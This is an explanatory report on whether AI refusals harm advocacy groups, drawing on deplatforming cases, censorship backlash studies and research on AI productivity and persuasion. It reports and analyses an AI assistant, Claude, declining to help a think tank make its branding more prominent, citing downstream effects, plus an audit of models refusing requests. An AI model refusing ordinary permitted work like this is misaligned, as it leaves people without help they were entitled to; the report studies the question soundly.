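Banning a whole community gives all its members a reason to move at once, whereas followers of one banned person would have to leave their other contacts behind. Banning many related communities together may make it harder for members to regroup on the original platform. Reddit closed r/GenderCritical in its mass ban of June 2020, along with some closely related forums. Russo and colleagues think these simultaneous closures explain why its members, unlike those of the other two forums they studied, did not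 shift towards similar forums on Reddit.

These explanations are plausible, but no study has tested them separately. The_Donald had all four advantages: a ready site, a strong identity, active leaders and a restriction that affected almost everyone. Researchers also tend to study successful moves. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose two communities whose leaders had supported a move to a public website, partly because communities that scatter across private chat groups are much harder to track. The typical banned community may therefore fare worse than the published cases.

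An established advocacy group can still reach its supporters through its own website and mailing list, so a social media ban would probably hurt recruitment more than retention. Switching to an alternative is even easier after an AI refusal, because an employee can use a different assistant alone, while a social network is useful only if other people are on it.

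## What happens when a host or payment company withdraws?

An organisation that loses its web host or payment company usually finds a replacement within days or months. It suffers most when several suppliers leave at about the same time or without warning, or when every replacement depends on the same few companies. These withdrawals resemble AI refusals more closely than account bans do, because the organisation loses something it needs for its work while its followers still want to hear from it. Of the cases below, only Parler's has a causal estimate. The others are case histories, which cannot show what would have happened without the withdrawal.

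### Parler's six weeks offline

Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler on 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler had about 2.3 million daily users and stayed offline until 25 February, when it reopened with another host. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) examined whether those users left fringe social media or moved to other fringe sites.

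The study used data on 112,705 Americans who let the research company Nielsen track their browsing in exchange for payment. The data covered Parler and ten other lightly moderated services, including Gab, Rumble, Telegram and 4chan. It included people who read without posting, whom most studies of bans miss.

Across the whole panel, use of these services was higher while Parler was offline than before. That could simply reflect interest in the news, so the researchers made a narrower comparison of 996 people. Of these, 344 had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020. The other 652 had spent that long on similar services but not on Parler. The researchers matched the groups on demographics and earlier activity, then used difference-in-differences to compare December with the shutdown:

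| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe services | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe services, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

Of every 100 Parler users on phones, about 18 fewer visited Parler on a given day and about 16 more visited another fringe service. The 95% intervals for the increase in visits to other fringe services are about 6 to 16 percentage points on computers and 10 to 22 on phones. Users clearly moved to other services, but the comparison included so few people that the study could have missed a modest change in total fringe use.

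The study counted only whether someone visited a site, so a person who swapped an hour on Parler for a minute on Gab would appear equally active. But it could also have underestimated the increase among Parler's users. The comparison group was already using the sites that Parler's users joined, and may have visited more too if the newcomers made those sites livelier.

Parler lost nearly all its activity for six weeks, while activity on competing platforms rose. If an advocacy group's website went offline, its readers might also turn to like-minded groups, which would hurt the group more than its cause. An AI refusal leaves the group's website up, so it gives readers no such reason to leave.

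### Kiwi Farms and its many suppliers

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organise harassment, especially of transgender and disabled people. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) describes how it had lost many suppliers by 2022. Hundreds of small hosting companies dropped it between 2014 and 2019, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal did so in 2016. In July 2021 the company that registered its web address gave it 14 days to find another registrar. None of these withdrawals noticeably reduced activity on the forum.

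In August 2022 a member of the forum made a false report that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian trans activist, who then started a campaign to get the forum taken offline. On 3 September Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum from attackers who flood a website with fake traffic until it stops responding. A Russian replacement, DDoS-Guard, dropped the forum two days later, and a second replacement, DiamWall, did so on 15 September. In October several backbone networks, the large carriers that connect the rest of the internet, refused to carry the forum's traffic.

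Visitors followed the forum from one web address to the next. Before September, nearly all of them used its main address. After a brief surge of curiosity about the dispute, about 60% of the traffic went to a Russian address. Companies soon cut that off too, and most visitors moved through four more addresses in turn. Many members also talked on the messaging service Telegram. On some days in October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. Vu and colleagues found no significant increase in activity on the forum's main rival, Lolcow Farm.

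The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October. By 22 October, between the two shutdowns, nearly all visitors were using the main address again, but there were only about half as many as before. Posts, threads and active users were also down by about half at the end of 2022. Activity later returned to its earlier level for a time. Between May and July 2023, the forum moved mainly to the dark web, which requires special software to visit.

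Vu and colleagues report that 87% of casual members left, compared with about half of the core members, who had written most of the posts. Both figures overstate the effect because they include everyone who had posted since 2013. Someone who wrote one comment in 2014 and never came back is counted as leaving because of the shutdown. The halving of daily activity is better evidence, though it is also a before-and-after comparison. Core members who stayed posted nearly as often as before, about 3 times a day instead of 3.5, so most of the decline came from people leaving.

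The owner of Kiwi Farms persisted longer than the people campaigning against the forum. The campaigners posted nearly 900 tweets on 25 August 2022 but almost none a few weeks after Cloudflare withdrew. Meanwhile, according to *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025), the owner rebuilt the site on his own servers and wrote his own protection against attacks. By January 2023 the backbone networks had stopped blocking him. When Cloudflare failed for several hours in November 2025, X and ChatGPT became hard to reach but Kiwi Farms stayed online. Yen relies heavily on the owner's boastful posts, but the site clearly survived. Yen notes that most site owners would lack the skill or determination to do the same.

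### Why withdrawal without warning does more damage

Squire (2023) found in four case studies that sudden withdrawals did more lasting damage than announced ones. The report, *Bad Gateway*, was written for the ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism and extremism. Squire tracked the sites on two daily lists of the million most popular websites. The rankings show broad rises and falls but not how many visitors a site lost, and a site can also fall because a search engine demoted it.

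The best evidence comes from 8chan, an anonymous message board that lost its web address twice. In January 2015, the company that registered the address cancelled it over images of child sexual abuse but let the owner redirect visitors to a new one. 8chan regained its ranking in less than a month. In August 2019, after the third mass shooting that year whose perpetrator had posted a manifesto on the site, Cloudflare and the registration company Tucows both dropped it. Another company, Epik, replaced them within a day but withdrew two days later. There was no redirect this time, and when 8chan relaunched in November as 8kun, it never regained its former ranking.

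A site that gets notice can copy its files, hire a new supplier before the old one leaves and tell visitors where to go. Without notice, visitors find a dead link, and some never learn the new address. Kiwi Farms' easy move in 2021, when it had 14 days' notice, fits this explanation. But the two 8chan cases also differed in other ways. More companies withdrew in 2019, and the site had just become notorious for its connection to mass murder, which may have deterred visitors as well as suppliers.

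r/The_Donald had the most warning. Its replacement site was already among the 10,000 most popular websites on one of the lists when Reddit banned the forum in June 2020, though it drew only about a fifth as many users as the forum had. In January 2021 the site's owner closed it voluntarily, and the community moved to another address. The resulting small fall in its ranking disappeared within six months.

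The neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer had almost no warning before it lost its service providers in August 2017. Within days of its mocking victims of the violence at a white-supremacist rally in Charlottesville, GoDaddy, Google, Tucows and Cloudflare had all refused to serve it. It found new protection against attacks but had to change its web address at least 16 times. The two ranking lists differ on how quickly this hurt the site. On one, its ranking had fallen to a quarter or less of its earlier level by late November. On the other, some early replacement addresses ranked nearly as high as the original, and the site was struggling to hold its audience only by 2020, after about a dozen address changes. Readers may follow a site through a few moves and then give up.

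Squire's remaining case, Nick Fuentes, is less useful here because it is closer to a platform ban than to the loss of a supplier. Fuentes lost his accounts on YouTube and the streaming service DLive but never lost a web host or address. He paid to build his own streaming service, where his nightly audience was in the thousands, down from tens of thousands on DLive.

All four cases also involve people who chose to carry on. If some sites close for good when they lose a supplier, these cases understate the average damage.

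### WikiLeaks and the payment companies

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing American diplomatic cables in late November 2010. Within days PayPal, Visa, MasterCard, Bank of America and Western Union stopped handling its donations. Computerworld reported that the German foundation that collected money for WikiLeaks received more than €1.3 million in 2010, €139,400 in 2011 and almost €69,000 in 2012. In 2011 WikiLeaks spent €660,500, nearly five times what it received.

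Donations to WikiLeaks fell by 84%, from an average of roughly €73,000 a month in 2010, excluding December, to €12,000 a month in 2011. December 2010 is excluded because the cables made it an exceptional month, with donations of about €500,000, according to Deseret News. WikiLeaks estimated the loss at 95% (Associated Press, 2011), but its 2010 average included December, which exaggerates the fall.

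The blockade may not explain all of the 84%. Truthout reported that donors sent $960,000 by bank transfer in 2010, and a transfer to a German foundation needs neither PayPal nor a credit card. But total donations in 2011, by any method, were only about a fifth of that sum. Some donors had probably lost interest once the cables were no longer news, and others may have found a foreign bank transfer too much trouble.

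Losing money also left WikiLeaks with less time for its work. Silicon UK reported that in October 2011, after living on its reserves for eleven months, WikiLeaks announced it would put its remaining resources into fighting the blockade. A new American charity, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, began taking donations for WikiLeaks in 2012 and later concluded that the blockade had ended.

### The Canadian convoy's two fundraising sites

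In January 2022 Canadian truck drivers and their supporters occupied streets in central Ottawa to protest against Covid-19 rules. They raised money on GoFundMe, which suspended the campaign on 2 February and removed it two days later, after police and the mayor reported violence and threats. The company told the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency that it had paid out only C$1 million before the suspension (*Evidence*, 2022). Donors got the rest back.

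The organisers replaced GoFundMe almost at once with GiveSendGo, a smaller company that was eager to have them. They had raised about C$10.1 million on GoFundMe in under three weeks. Records obtained by The Intercept (2022) show that by mid-February donors had given US$9.6 million, or more than C$12 million, to two campaigns on GiveSendGo. Judged by fundraising alone, GoFundMe's withdrawal seems to have done no harm.

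But the organisers received very little of the new money. A payment processor stopped it from reaching their lawyer's account, and court orders froze what remained. The organisers spent only about C$1 million of the roughly C$25 million raised by all methods, according to Global News' *Emergencies Act inquiry*. About C$18 million went back to donors, and most of the rest went into an account held for a lawsuit. Cash and Bitcoin were harder to stop. According to CTV News' *9 things you might have missed in the Emergencies Act inquiry report*, the official inquiry estimated that supporters in Ottawa gave up to C$20,000 a day in cash.

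A new fundraising site was not enough because such sites depend on other companies. Payment processors hold the donations and in turn rely on banks and card networks, as GoFundMe's president told a parliamentary committee (Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security, *Evidence*, 2022). *Crowdfunding platforms as conduits for ideological struggle and extremism* (Wade, Baker and Walsh, 2023) lists several earlier sites for far-right fundraising, such as Hatreon, that soon closed, often because processors and hosts had refused to serve them.

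### Suppliers, switching time and coordination

The cases differ in how many suppliers withdrew, how long it took to replace them, and whether the suppliers acted together:

| Case | Suppliers that withdrew | Time to find a replacement | Acted together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | One web host | Six weeks | Only one host involved |
| Kiwi Farms | At least ten, including backbone networks | Days or weeks each time | One after another, under the same public pressure |
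| Daily Stormer | Four at first, then many more | Over three months for an address that lasted even two months | The first four within days |
| 8chan in 2019 | Three | About three months | Within days |
| WikiLeaks | Five payment companies | One to two years | Within days |
| Ottawa convoy | One fundraising site, then a payment processor | Days for the site, never for most of the money | No, but courts also intervened |

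The Daily Stormer, 8chan and WikiLeaks, which each lost several essential suppliers within days, suffered the longest-lasting damage. As far as is known, the suppliers in each case had no formal agreement, but they all faced the same scandal or public pressure at once, which had much the same effect. Six notorious cases cannot establish a rule, though, and a lawful think tank would probably find willing suppliers sooner than a neo-Nazi site would.

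An AI refusal normally involves one of many suppliers, and a group can switch to another in minutes. On these two measures, a refusal should harm the group even less than losing a single host harmed Parler.

A group needs only one assistant that will help, so refusals would matter more if every good assistant turned the same group down. There is no public sign that AI companies have agreed to do this, and their rules differ considerably. But a campaign like the one against Kiwi Farms could pressure several companies at once, or similar training could lead their models to refuse the same work. The Oversight Board's audit found some overlap in what models refused, but two models refused none of the requests for critical material.

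A group that switches apps could meet the same refusal, because many writing and design apps run on a model from one of a few large AI companies. Similarly, the convoy's organisers changed fundraising sites but still depended on a payment processor. A group could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers, which takes some technical skill but much less than Kiwi Farms' owner needed to replace Cloudflare.

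Advance notice makes little difference when an AI model refuses a single task, because the group learns of the refusal at once and still has its files. Notice would matter if a provider closed the account of a group that had built its donor database or website tools around one model. Staff would have to connect the tools to another model and check that they still worked. With a few weeks' notice, they could switch before the old service stopped, as Kiwi Farms did when it had 14 days to move its web address.

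## Does being refused bring a group attention and support?

Being refused can bring a group attention and support, but the attention tends to fade quickly, and most AI refusals never become public. The strongest evidence comes from state censorship, where people lose something they use or see a speaker go to prison. When an AI declines a design task, the public has much less to be curious or angry about.

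A refusal could backfire in three ways. It could bring publicity, so that more people hear of the group. It could provoke reactance, the urge to resist a restriction, which makes people want what someone has forbidden. It could also create a grievance, leading existing supporters to give more money or do more work because they think the group has been wronged. Each effect can occur without the others. For example, a news story might introduce Heartland to thousands of readers who soon forget it, while an angry email to its donors might raise money without anyone new hearing of it.

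### Publicity

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it. For example, after France's intelligence agency allegedly asked for part of a French Wikipedia article to be removed, the article became the site's most viewed page.

In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) examined whether this happens regularly by studying well-known Saudis whom the government had jailed in connection with their online activity. They found 49 such people, 36 of whom still had active Twitter accounts. One was Loujain al-Hathloul, who live-tweeted her attempt to drive into the country in 2014, while it still banned women from driving.

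In Saudi Arabia, Google searches for the prisoners' names rose sharply just after the arrests and soon returned to their earlier level. The rise was too brief to show up when the researchers compared the month before an arrest with the month after. The arrests may not have caused all of it, because Twitter users had begun mentioning the prisoners more often about ten days beforehand, perhaps in response to the posts that got the prisoners arrested.

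Retweets, another measure of attention, stayed higher for longer. The prisoners' tweets averaged 60 retweets each in the year after their release, compared with 13 in the year before their arrest. But the prisoners were tweeting less by then, and Twitter had grown, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the arrests.

Attention helps a group only if people want what it offers. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave randomly chosen students in Beijing free software for bypassing China's internet censorship. Their 2018 draft reports that only 55% of the students who received the software without further encouragement activated it, while 86% of students who won a free video-streaming account activated it within a week. Of the students who actively used the software, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news sites.

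Other students received the software along with four months of encouragement. For the first two months, they received newsletters about blocked news sites and how their coverage differed from domestic news. The newsletters had little effect on what students read. For the next two months, students could win $2.50 by answering quiz questions whose answers were on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. They started reading the site and continued after the quizzes ended, and about 23% of this group later paid to keep the software.

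A news story about a refused group is more like the newsletters than the quizzes. Readers learn that the group exists and that somebody objects to it, but the story does not get them to read the group's work.

People go to more trouble to keep something they already use. Chen and Yang cite a 2018 study by Hobbs and Roberts of the Chinese government's sudden block of Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In a day, VPN Express, an app for getting around the block, rose from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China.

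The same software also gave people access to other banned sites. About six times as many people as usual opened Twitter accounts from mainland China. Sign-ups did not jump similarly in Hong Kong, where Instagram remained available, so interest in the protests probably does not explain the increase. Most of the accounts the new users followed belonged to entertainers or athletes, but views of banned Wikipedia pages about Chinese politics also rose.

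Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect" and distinguish it from the Streisand effect, because Instagram lost users. In their sample, the number of people posting to it each day from mainland China fell by 47%. The sites that gained most were ones the government had blocked years earlier, such as Twitter. A crisis can also give people a reason to evade censorship, as Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022) found in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*.

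An AI refusal gives a group's readers no similar reason to go looking, because only the employee using the assistant has lost anything.

### The appeal of forbidden speech

*The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (Worchel, Arnold and Baker, 1975) describes the first two reactance experiments in which researchers told students that a speech they were about to hear had been banned. In 1971, Ashmore and colleagues told students that a dean had censored the speech. The students moved towards the speaker's position without hearing the speech, whether or not they had agreed with that position beforehand. In 1973, Worchel and Arnold found the same shift whether students liked or disliked the group responsible for the ban.

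The 1975 experiment used 194 students and two speeches to test whether a more respected censor would change the result. One speech praised mixed dormitories, which most students supported, and the other argued that police should never be allowed on campus, a position most opposed. The experimenter blamed the ban on either a campus Christian association that students liked or the John Birch Society, a far-right group they disliked. Some students also heard that the censor had just completed a two-year study of the subject.

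Students rated their wish to hear the speech from 1 (very much) to 21 (very little). For the dormitory speech, the average was 10.5 among students who had not heard of a ban and 5.4 among those who had, a large increase in interest. A ban reduced interest in only one situation, when the liked and apparently expert group banned the speech about police. Those students also did not move towards the speech's position.

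Many people who hear about the Heartland refusal may be in a similar situation. Those who accept mainstream climate science and trust Claude see it refuse to help with a view they already reject, while conservatives who distrust technology companies see one censoring a view they may share.

More recent experiments also suggest that reactions to censorship differ along political lines, as the headline of PsyPost's *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines* indicates. In one study, 390 people imagined that someone had censored information about Covid-19 and were asked whether they would take this as a sign that the information was harmful or false, or that powerful people were hiding something valuable. In another, 973 people read an invented headline about vaccine risks, presented either neutrally or as censored.

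In one part of the 1973 experiment, the experimenter told some students that a group had objected to the speech but that he would play it anyway. Students who liked the group became less interested in the speech and moved away from its position, while those who disliked the group became more interested and moved towards it. Heartland's articles and videos are also still available, so an AI refusal may lower interest among people who trust the AI company and raise it among people who don't. Whether Heartland gains overall would then depend on who hears about the refusal.

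These experiments measured what students said minutes after learning of a ban. Students who say they want to hear a speech may not go looking for it. But in April 2016, Chen and Yang saw a subgroup of students spend significantly more time on *The Economist*'s site after noticing that China had blocked it over its coverage of the country's leaders. These students already had the software to get around the block.

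Staff who receive a refusal could also feel reactance, but people do not resent every restriction on their work. *A surprising lack of consequences when constraining language* reports that 997 students who had to avoid common labels for groups of people while writing essays showed few of the psychological effects the researchers looked for.

### Grievance among supporters

To measure how the Saudi arrests affected what the prisoners themselves said, Pan and Siegel paid Arabic speakers to rate their tweets about the government from −1 (critical) to 1 (supportive). The tweets averaged −0.7 in the month before the prisoners' arrest and 0.15 in the month after their release. Over the following year their tweets became critical again, but less so than before the arrests. They also tweeted less, presumably because they feared going back to prison. An AI refusal carries no such threat, so it gives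 a group little reason to go quiet.

The prisoners' followers mentioned and retweeted the prisoners about as often as before, and their political tweets became somewhat more critical of the monarchy and its policies. Pan and Siegel call this a backlash, but the increase was not consistently statistically significant.

The sample also leaves out some of the people most likely to have been scared off. To measure changes in tone, the researchers used about 30,000 people who had interacted with a prisoner at least once before the arrest and at least once after it, which excluded anyone who stopped interacting altogether. About 13% of users who engaged with the prisoners did so only before the arrests, though many may simply have lost interest. The safer conclusion is that the arrests failed to silence most followers. Similar dissidents who had not been jailed also carried on as before.

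Grievance helps an advocacy group most when supporters give money or time rather than just tweet. The Canadian truckers' supporters gave more on GiveSendGo than they had on GoFundMe before GoFundMe dropped the campaign. Anger at GoFundMe may have contributed, but the protest was also at its height and donors were getting their earlier gifts back. Donations to WikiLeaks also surged in the month payment companies cut it off, when its leaked cables were world news. They then collapsed, so even if outrage produced some of that money, it did not make up for the lost payment services for long.

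Many people put up with restrictions they dislike. For *Regulating Social Media* (2025), Khatiwada, Ciuba and colleagues surveyed 108 TikTok users in Nepal just after the government lifted a nine-month ban on the app. The users were sceptical of such bans but often accepted them without active opposition, even though they had lost a service they used. Supporters of a group that had to find another web designer have lost much less, so they may be even less likely to protest.

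A group could use its mailing list to test how grievance over a refusal affects donations. It would send a random half of its supporters a fundraising appeal that mentions the refusal, send the rest the same appeal without the mention, and compare the donations. It would need to track donations for several months, because some supporters might only be giving earlier than they had planned.

### Why famous cases mislead

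We hear about the refusals that drew attention, so backfire looks more common than it is. Suppose AI assistants turn down 1,000 requests from advocacy groups. Users publish 20 of these refusals, and five bring the group involved a noticeable increase in attention, so the true rate of backfire is 0.5%. Someone who looked only at the published cases would put the rate at 25%, and someone who knew only the five that made the news would think refusals nearly always backfire.

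Evidence for the Streisand effect in general has the same problem. People remember the French Wikipedia article because the attempt to remove it failed publicly. When someone gets a page removed quietly, few people hear about it.

Pan and Siegel studied only arrests that the press had reported widely, since they wanted to know how the public reacts. Their results may not apply to arrests that nobody heard about, and Pan and Siegel expect less backlash when repression is covert. Laboratory experiments avoid this selection because the researchers decide who learns of a ban. But the researchers tell everyone in the censorship group about it, so the results show how people react once they know, not how often they would find out.

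A company setting a general rule should consider the rate across all 1,000 refusals, but a company whose refusal is already in the newspapers should give more weight to the rate among the 20.

### What makes a backfire more likely

Visibility matters most, because people cannot react to a refusal they never hear about. Pan and Siegel expect backlash mainly when the target is prominent and supporters don't think they will be punished themselves. An AI refusal meets the second condition, because nobody risks punishment by donating to a think tank that Claude refused to help.

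A sudden restriction is also more likely to backfire than a gradual one, especially if people have no good substitute. China slowed Google for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have given users time to get used to Chinese alternatives. Instagram users lost access overnight and had no close equivalent. An AI refusal is sudden too, but the user can usually find a substitute within minutes.

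The reason for a refusal also matters. In the 1975 experiment, a ban reduced interest only when the students disagreed with the speech and the censor seemed both likeable and expert. Refusing to make a logo more prominent is harder to justify than refusing to write false claims about vaccines, so it makes a better story. In his Blaze Media column, Kendal emphasises that his colleague had not asked Claude to fabricate data or break the law.

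AI refusals are unusually easy to publicise because they are already in writing. Claude explained its refusal in full to Kendal's colleague, and Kendal reprinted the explanation and singled out "downstream effect" as its most troubling phrase. A shorter refusal would have given him less to quote, though it might have seemed more arbitrary.

But usually only one person sees the refusal, and they want to finish a task, so rewording the request is quicker than writing a column. Publishing the refusal also does little good without an audience, which Kendal had through a national outlet. A small group with no press contacts would lose the same help and probably get no publicity.

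### The response to the Heartland refusal

Kendal's column gave Heartland some free publicity, including the address of the website Heartland was trying to promote. But Kendal wrote mostly about the power of AI companies, warning that a religious school or a gun rights group could be refused next, and said almost nothing about Heartland's case against mainstream climate science. The column may win Heartland allies who have no interest in climate policy, but it does little to persuade anyone about the climate. It ran in a conservative outlet, so many of its readers were probably sympathetic already.

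The refusal does not appear to have become a major story elsewhere. Kendal does not ask readers to donate to Heartland, but the page asks for tips to help keep Blaze Media free of "big tech censorship". If the column angered any readers into giving, their money may have gone to Blaze Media.

A researcher could estimate the effect on attention by comparing Google searches for Heartland and for similar think tanks before and after 18 June, when the column appeared. April would be a poor baseline because Zeldin's speech at Heartland's conference was in the news that month. Measuring the effect on donations would require monthly figures from Heartland, since a brief rise would not show up in an annual total.

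An experiment could test more directly how people react to AI refusals. All participants would read about a climate conference. Some would also learn that an AI assistant had declined to design its website, and others that a human freelancer had. The researchers would then record who visited the site and who donated part of their payment to the organisers. Comparing the assistant with the freelancer would show whether people react more strongly when an AI company's product refuses. The researchers should break down the results by political views, because an average near zero could hide a gain among conservatives and an equal loss among liberals.

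## How much influence does AI help add?

Refusing to help a group cannot reduce its influence by more than the help would have added. AI clearly increases how much people produce, but audiences do not grow as fast as output, so much of the extra output never reaches anyone. The largest effects on opinion come from AI that argues with people directly, which is different from editing a leaflet or designing a website.

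### From AI use to finished work

The most detailed evidence comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people in the later year might have been using AI privately. They then compared how much the two produced at each stage of the work:

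| Stage | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers using AI tools made 180% more commits but released only 30% more software. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the release figure excludes the effect of the newest tools, which work unsupervised, because those tools cannot release software themselves.

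Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate the tool's estimated effect. Demirer and colleagues tried to limit this bias by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks. As a check, they also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

They think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code, test it and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other. If the two counted equally in a single step, even unlimited AI output would raise the finished product by only 26% under the standard economic formula, unless people also did more.

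An advocacy group has similar bottlenecks, since someone must check a report's facts, get the director's approval and book conference speakers. But Demirer and colleagues warn that their percentages may not apply outside software. A small job such as adding branding to a web page is also more like a commit than a release, so AI may speed it up a lot.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) asked 2,234 Americans to make adverts for a think tank's annual report, a task much like a think tank's own work. They randomly gave each person either a human partner or an AI partner that could chat, write text and generate images. People with an AI partner made 50% more adverts each, with better text but worse images than those made by human teams. The AI generated images with DALL-E 3, released in 2023, so the gap in image quality may since have narrowed. The adverts made with AI also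 resembled one another more.

Ju and Aral compared working with AI to working with a human colleague, so an employee who would otherwise work alone might gain more from AI. They cite a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang in which AI cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of the results by 18%.

Marketing material contains much bigger numbers. When Anthropic announced a discounted plan for nonprofits, it wrote that the research organisation IDinsight "reports working up to 16× faster" with Claude. This is a customer's own claim, repeated by the company selling the product, and "up to" describes the best case. Even a true 16-fold gain on one task may not change a group's output much. An employee who spends one day a week drafting would save slightly less than that day by drafting 16 times as fast.

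Anthropic is also piloting Claude with more than 60 charities. If it gave a random half of them access a few months before the rest, it could measure how much more the early group published and whether that group raised more money.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, which switched to AI on a known date. The site posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian-linked influence operation, which the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023. Its archive is a rare before-and-after record of AI use by people trying to influence opinion, though the site was nothing like a lawful think tank.

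Until 20 September 2023 the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced the source's name with its own. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a chosen slant. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes along with the articles. One note described the article as favouring Republicans and Donald Trump, as requested. Others contained scores for articles' importance, which suggests that the operators also used AI to choose what to publish.

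Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period before the switch. Output had dropped in the two months just before the switch, so comparing with those months would have made the increase look larger. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as staffing, so AI may not explain the whole rise.

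Individual articles also mixed more topics than before. The researchers used software to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, which is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all the topics, where *p* is a topic's share of the article. Entropy is zero when an article covers a single topic and highest when it covers all 28 equally. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This increase is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered a wider range of topics.

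Other evidence shows more directly that the site's coverage changed. It started using mainstream and foreign-language sources that it could not have copied unaltered, because they lacked the right slant or were not in English. It published more about guns, crime and international news and less about American domestic news. The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 probably explains some of the foreign coverage, but guns and crime still featured more often after the researchers allowed for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

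Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site's switch to AI and ten published after. Reading either kind made people considerably more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI versions, but the difference was not statistically significant. People found the site equally credible whether the articles they read came from before or after the switch.

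AI therefore gave the operators more articles without making each one more or less persuasive. But fairly practised partisans at established outlets wrote the older articles, so AI might make articles more persuasive for a group whose own staff write badly.

The study did not measure how many people read the site. Its best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. Wack and colleagues think the routine articles mainly served to make such stories look like the work of a real newspaper. This gives some support to Claude's concern, in the Heartland case, that a more polished site makes misinformation more persuasive. But nobody has tested how much the routine articles helped, and Heartland already has a reputation, while DC Weekly had to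 invent one.

### From finished work to an audience

Making more material does not make more people look at it. Demirer and colleagues also examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in some stores and hardly at all on SourceForge. But new apps did not attract more total use in their first three months in any of the four, as measured by downloads or ratings, and a growing share of them failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

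Ju and Aral ran their teams' adverts on X, where they were shown about five million times. Adverts with better text tended to get more clicks and longer reading of the report, and those with better images tended to have a lower cost per click, though some of these correlations were not statistically significant. Overall, adverts from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. AI would therefore have given a think tank with a fixed advertising budget more adverts to choose from, but not more readers.

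A publisher can also attract a large audience with AI-written material and then lose that audience. DeSmog's *AI 'Slop' Websites Are Publishing Climate Science Denial* describes Climate Cosmos, a site that published several stories a day, apparently with AI. One article carried the byline of a nonexistent climate scientist and quoted a survey by a nonexistent research institute. Another opened with what looked like an AI assistant's reply to the person who had requested the article.

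The site had more than 45,000 subscribers on MSN, Microsoft's news service, which has around 200 million visitors a month. In July 2025, all content from the site and its sister sites disappeared from MSN. Microsoft told DeSmog that it removes content that breaks its rules. The director of Climate Cosmos said the company had no interest in spreading misinformation and had taken down the articles in question as part of a quality review.

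Climate Cosmos may have wanted clicks rather than influence, as some of its articles supported climate action. AI supplied the articles, but the site reached its audience through MSN and lost it when the articles disappeared from the service. Heartland, Watts Up With That? and other groups that oppose climate policy also cited the site's work. An advocacy group can therefore benefit from AI-written material without using an AI assistant itself.

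Even if more output does not enlarge the total audience, a group without AI might lose part of its share to rivals that use it. This is a version of Kendal's argument that such groups fall behind. Demirer and colleagues cite a study of a stock-image marketplace where AI pictures took sales from established sellers. But buyers of stock images can easily swap one for another, while a think tank's supporters probably care who is speaking. The new apps that found few users also cannot have taken much attention from older ones. This loss is probably greatest where groups compete to reach the same strangers, such as people searching the web for information about climate change.

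### AI that talks to voters

In experiments, AI chatbots are very good at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved people about 9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive, but often less accurate. In a follow-up with one model, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month.

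AI can also be more persuasive than professionals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with elite debaters, including four world champions, and with canvassers from a fundraising firm. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. When people could donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

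These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original conversation.

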